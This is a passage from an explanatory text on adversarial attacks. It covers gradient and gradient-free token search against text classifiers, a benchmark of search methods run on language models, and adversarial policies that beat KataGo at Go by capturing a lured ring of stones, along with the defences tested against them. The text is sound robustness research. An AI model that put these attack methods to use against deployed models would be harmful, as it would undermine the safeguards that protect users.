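Another approach, continuous relaxation, treats word vectors like pixels. It moves them anywhere in the vector space with ordinary gradient steps, then replaces each one with the vector of a nearby token.

Starting from "a good film", gradient steps that lower s reduce x and raise y. At x = −2.4 and y = 0.6, the score is −0.02 and the attack seems to have succeeded. But no words have those values, and the nearest words give "a decent movie", which scores 0.5.

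The same thing can happen between two words. With "fine" as the adjective and y = 0.45, the score is −0.145. The nearest noun is "film", and "a fine film" scores 1.4. Nobody can type a word 45% of the way from "film" to "movie", so this point is not an input to the classifier as people use it. No labelling oracle could label it correctly either, so it can't be a counterexample, though it may suggest where to look for one.

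Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested defences by training their news classifier in several ways and attacking each version with HotFlip. The attack succeeded on 98.16% of articles after ordinary training, 87.43% after training with adversarial noise added to the character vectors, and 69.32% after training on real character swaps. Part of the last improvement probably comes from choosing the training swaps with the same method that the attack used.

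### Searching without a gradient

An attacker who can see only a model's scores can try random swaps and keep those that help. A genetic algorithm does this with a population of altered sentences. It favours the most promising ones, combines pairs by taking each word from one sentence or the other, and adds new random swaps. In the toy example, combining "a fine film" with "a good movie" can produce "a fine movie". *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019) describes an attack of this kind by Alzantot and colleagues, who also used a language model to discard substitutes that didn't fit the surrounding words.

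An attacker could instead search against a different model and hope the result transfers. Kuleshov and colleagues tested this on Yelp reviews. Changes made to fool an LSTM cut its accuracy to 33.2%, but changes made to fool three other models left the LSTM's accuracy between 80.8% and 88.5%. The models all learned from the same reviews, so we might expect more transfer if the misleading words came mainly from chance patterns in those reviews. However, each search stopped soon after its target gave the wrong answer, and small changes of this kind often fail to transfer between image models too.

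### Comparing search methods fairly

Published success rates don't reliably show which method searches best, because researchers test new methods with different models, loss functions and additions. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) present a software framework that lets researchers change one component and hold the others fixed. They ran 14 search methods on four language models, with the same objective and inputs and a limit of 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per run. Limiting operations is fairer than limiting steps, because a step can require far more computation in some methods than in others. They ranked the methods by the lowest loss each reached.

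Refined versions of gradient-guided substitution did best. Methods based on continuous relaxation did poorly, and HotFlip came last by a clear margin. One method was like the leading method but used random numbers in place of the gradient. Its average rank was about 5, compared with about 3 for the leading method and 4.5 for a standard gradient-based method. Differences above 1.48 were statistically significant. The gradient therefore helps, but a good search without it can do almost as well as a standard gradient-based method.

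The comparison is limited because Ben-Tov and Sharif didn't tune each method for each model, and some methods stopped after using less than a tenth of their allowance. When they repeated the test on models that turn text into vectors, the ranking was nearly the same (correlation 0.94). Token search thus affects large language models as well as small text classifiers.

### Small changes to a Go board

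Go is also discrete, but its rules can replace a human labelling oracle. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of points. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, a free program that plays far better than any person, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, and a search to explore possible continuations. Each "visit" adds one position to the search.

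*Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) adapted the usual small perturbation to Go by adding one or two stones where they didn't affect the outcome, then checking whether a program chose a bad move. Two stones were enough in over 90% of cases against networks playing without search and in over 58% against programs that searched 50 positions per move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, object that these positions are unrealistic. KataGo's input includes recent moves, so the altered input implies that KataGo had just played a pointless stone. An attacker who could force KataGo to play that move could also force it to resign. They therefore limited the attacker to legal moves in a normal game.

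### Training an opponent

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights or calculate gradients through it. It started with random weights and learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. An untrained adversary would lose every game against the full program, so it first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

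The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and the computer rules count the board as it stands. KataGo lost the points in a large area because a few of the adversary's stones were still there. Human players would normally agree that such stones are dead and remove them. KataGo did lose under the rules it was trained to use, but we learn little from the loss about its understanding of the game.

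Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. The researchers trained another adversary, which found a much more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The table shows this adversary's results against the original KataGo.

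| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a move takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware. The last row is based on only 50 games, so the true rate could be from about 58% to 84%, but KataGo clearly remained vulnerable.

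This adversary loses to human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo, so its wins come from exploiting a weakness in KataGo rather than from playing better Go. It also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs it hadn't trained against. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and he also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

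### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began to start 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. Soon afterwards, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against that version at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied this defence in later versions of KataGo and tested two more. The second was to alternate between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the new KataGo, for nine rounds. The third was to replace KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the way convolutional layers process small areas of the board. They trained new adversaries against all three defences.

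| Defence | Weakness exploited | Defender's visits per move | Won by the new adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | Unneeded gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, adversary trained separately | Ring | 512 | 81% |
| The same | Ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds, last adversary in the series | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
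| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the first row, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then can't recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The other adversaries all use rings that differ in size, location and the stones inside. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but learning to handle one did not reliably prepare KataGo for the next.

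The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary in the fourth and fifth rows almost stopped winning once the defender searched more. But that adversary had used less than 5% of the defender's training computation. The last adversary in the series had used 26%, and it still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues found that finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them. They suggest that a defence might succeed if researchers could generate a much wider variety of attacks with little computation.

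In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report a more hopeful result for a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. They started games from 24 positions that already contained a ring and had Wang and colleagues' adversary play each position 30 times. The adversary won 70.44% of the 720 games against a purely convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. However, they didn't train a new adversary against the mixed network, and the earlier defences had also held up well against old adversaries.

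Their measurements also suggest that the mixed network doesn't evaluate rings well. Each network predicted who would own the ring's stones at the end, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. The true answer is always −1 or 1, so the mixed network did about as well as one that answered 0 for every stone, which would have an error of 1. The convolutional network's larger error shows that it was confidently wrong.

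The cause of the weakness is still unclear. It doesn't require a purely convolutional design, since the transformer lost too. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect self-play, the usual training method, in which a program plays only against itself and may never meet certain strategies. But Ju and colleagues trained both of their networks on a million human games, and the convolutional one still misjudged rings. Self-play therefore can't be the whole explanation, although rings of this kind may be rare in human games too.

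### The assumption that the games refute

These games are not evidence against smoothness, because Wang and colleagues didn't measure how fast KataGo's scores change between similar boards, and the adversary's positions are far from those of ordinary play. The games also don't test robustness in a norm ball. Tseng and colleagues instead define robustness by whether a program makes losing mistakes that a person wouldn't, how much computation it takes to train an opponent that beats it, and how efficiently the program can overcome its weaknesses by searching more.

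Within a single game, KataGo's predictions show something close to an invariance failure. Its predicted chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before KataGo loses the ring. The position has gone from won to lost while the prediction has stayed the same. Nobody can say exactly when the position became lost, because the rules only decide the result of a finished game, and perfect play from the middle of a game is too hard to calculate.

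The games most directly refute the assumption that a program with excellent average results must also be hard to beat for an opponent who looks for its weaknesses. That assumption seemed likely to hold in Go, since KataGo is far stronger than any person and learned by playing an opponent that was always trying to win. But KataGo was playing against itself, so its opponent had the same blind spot.
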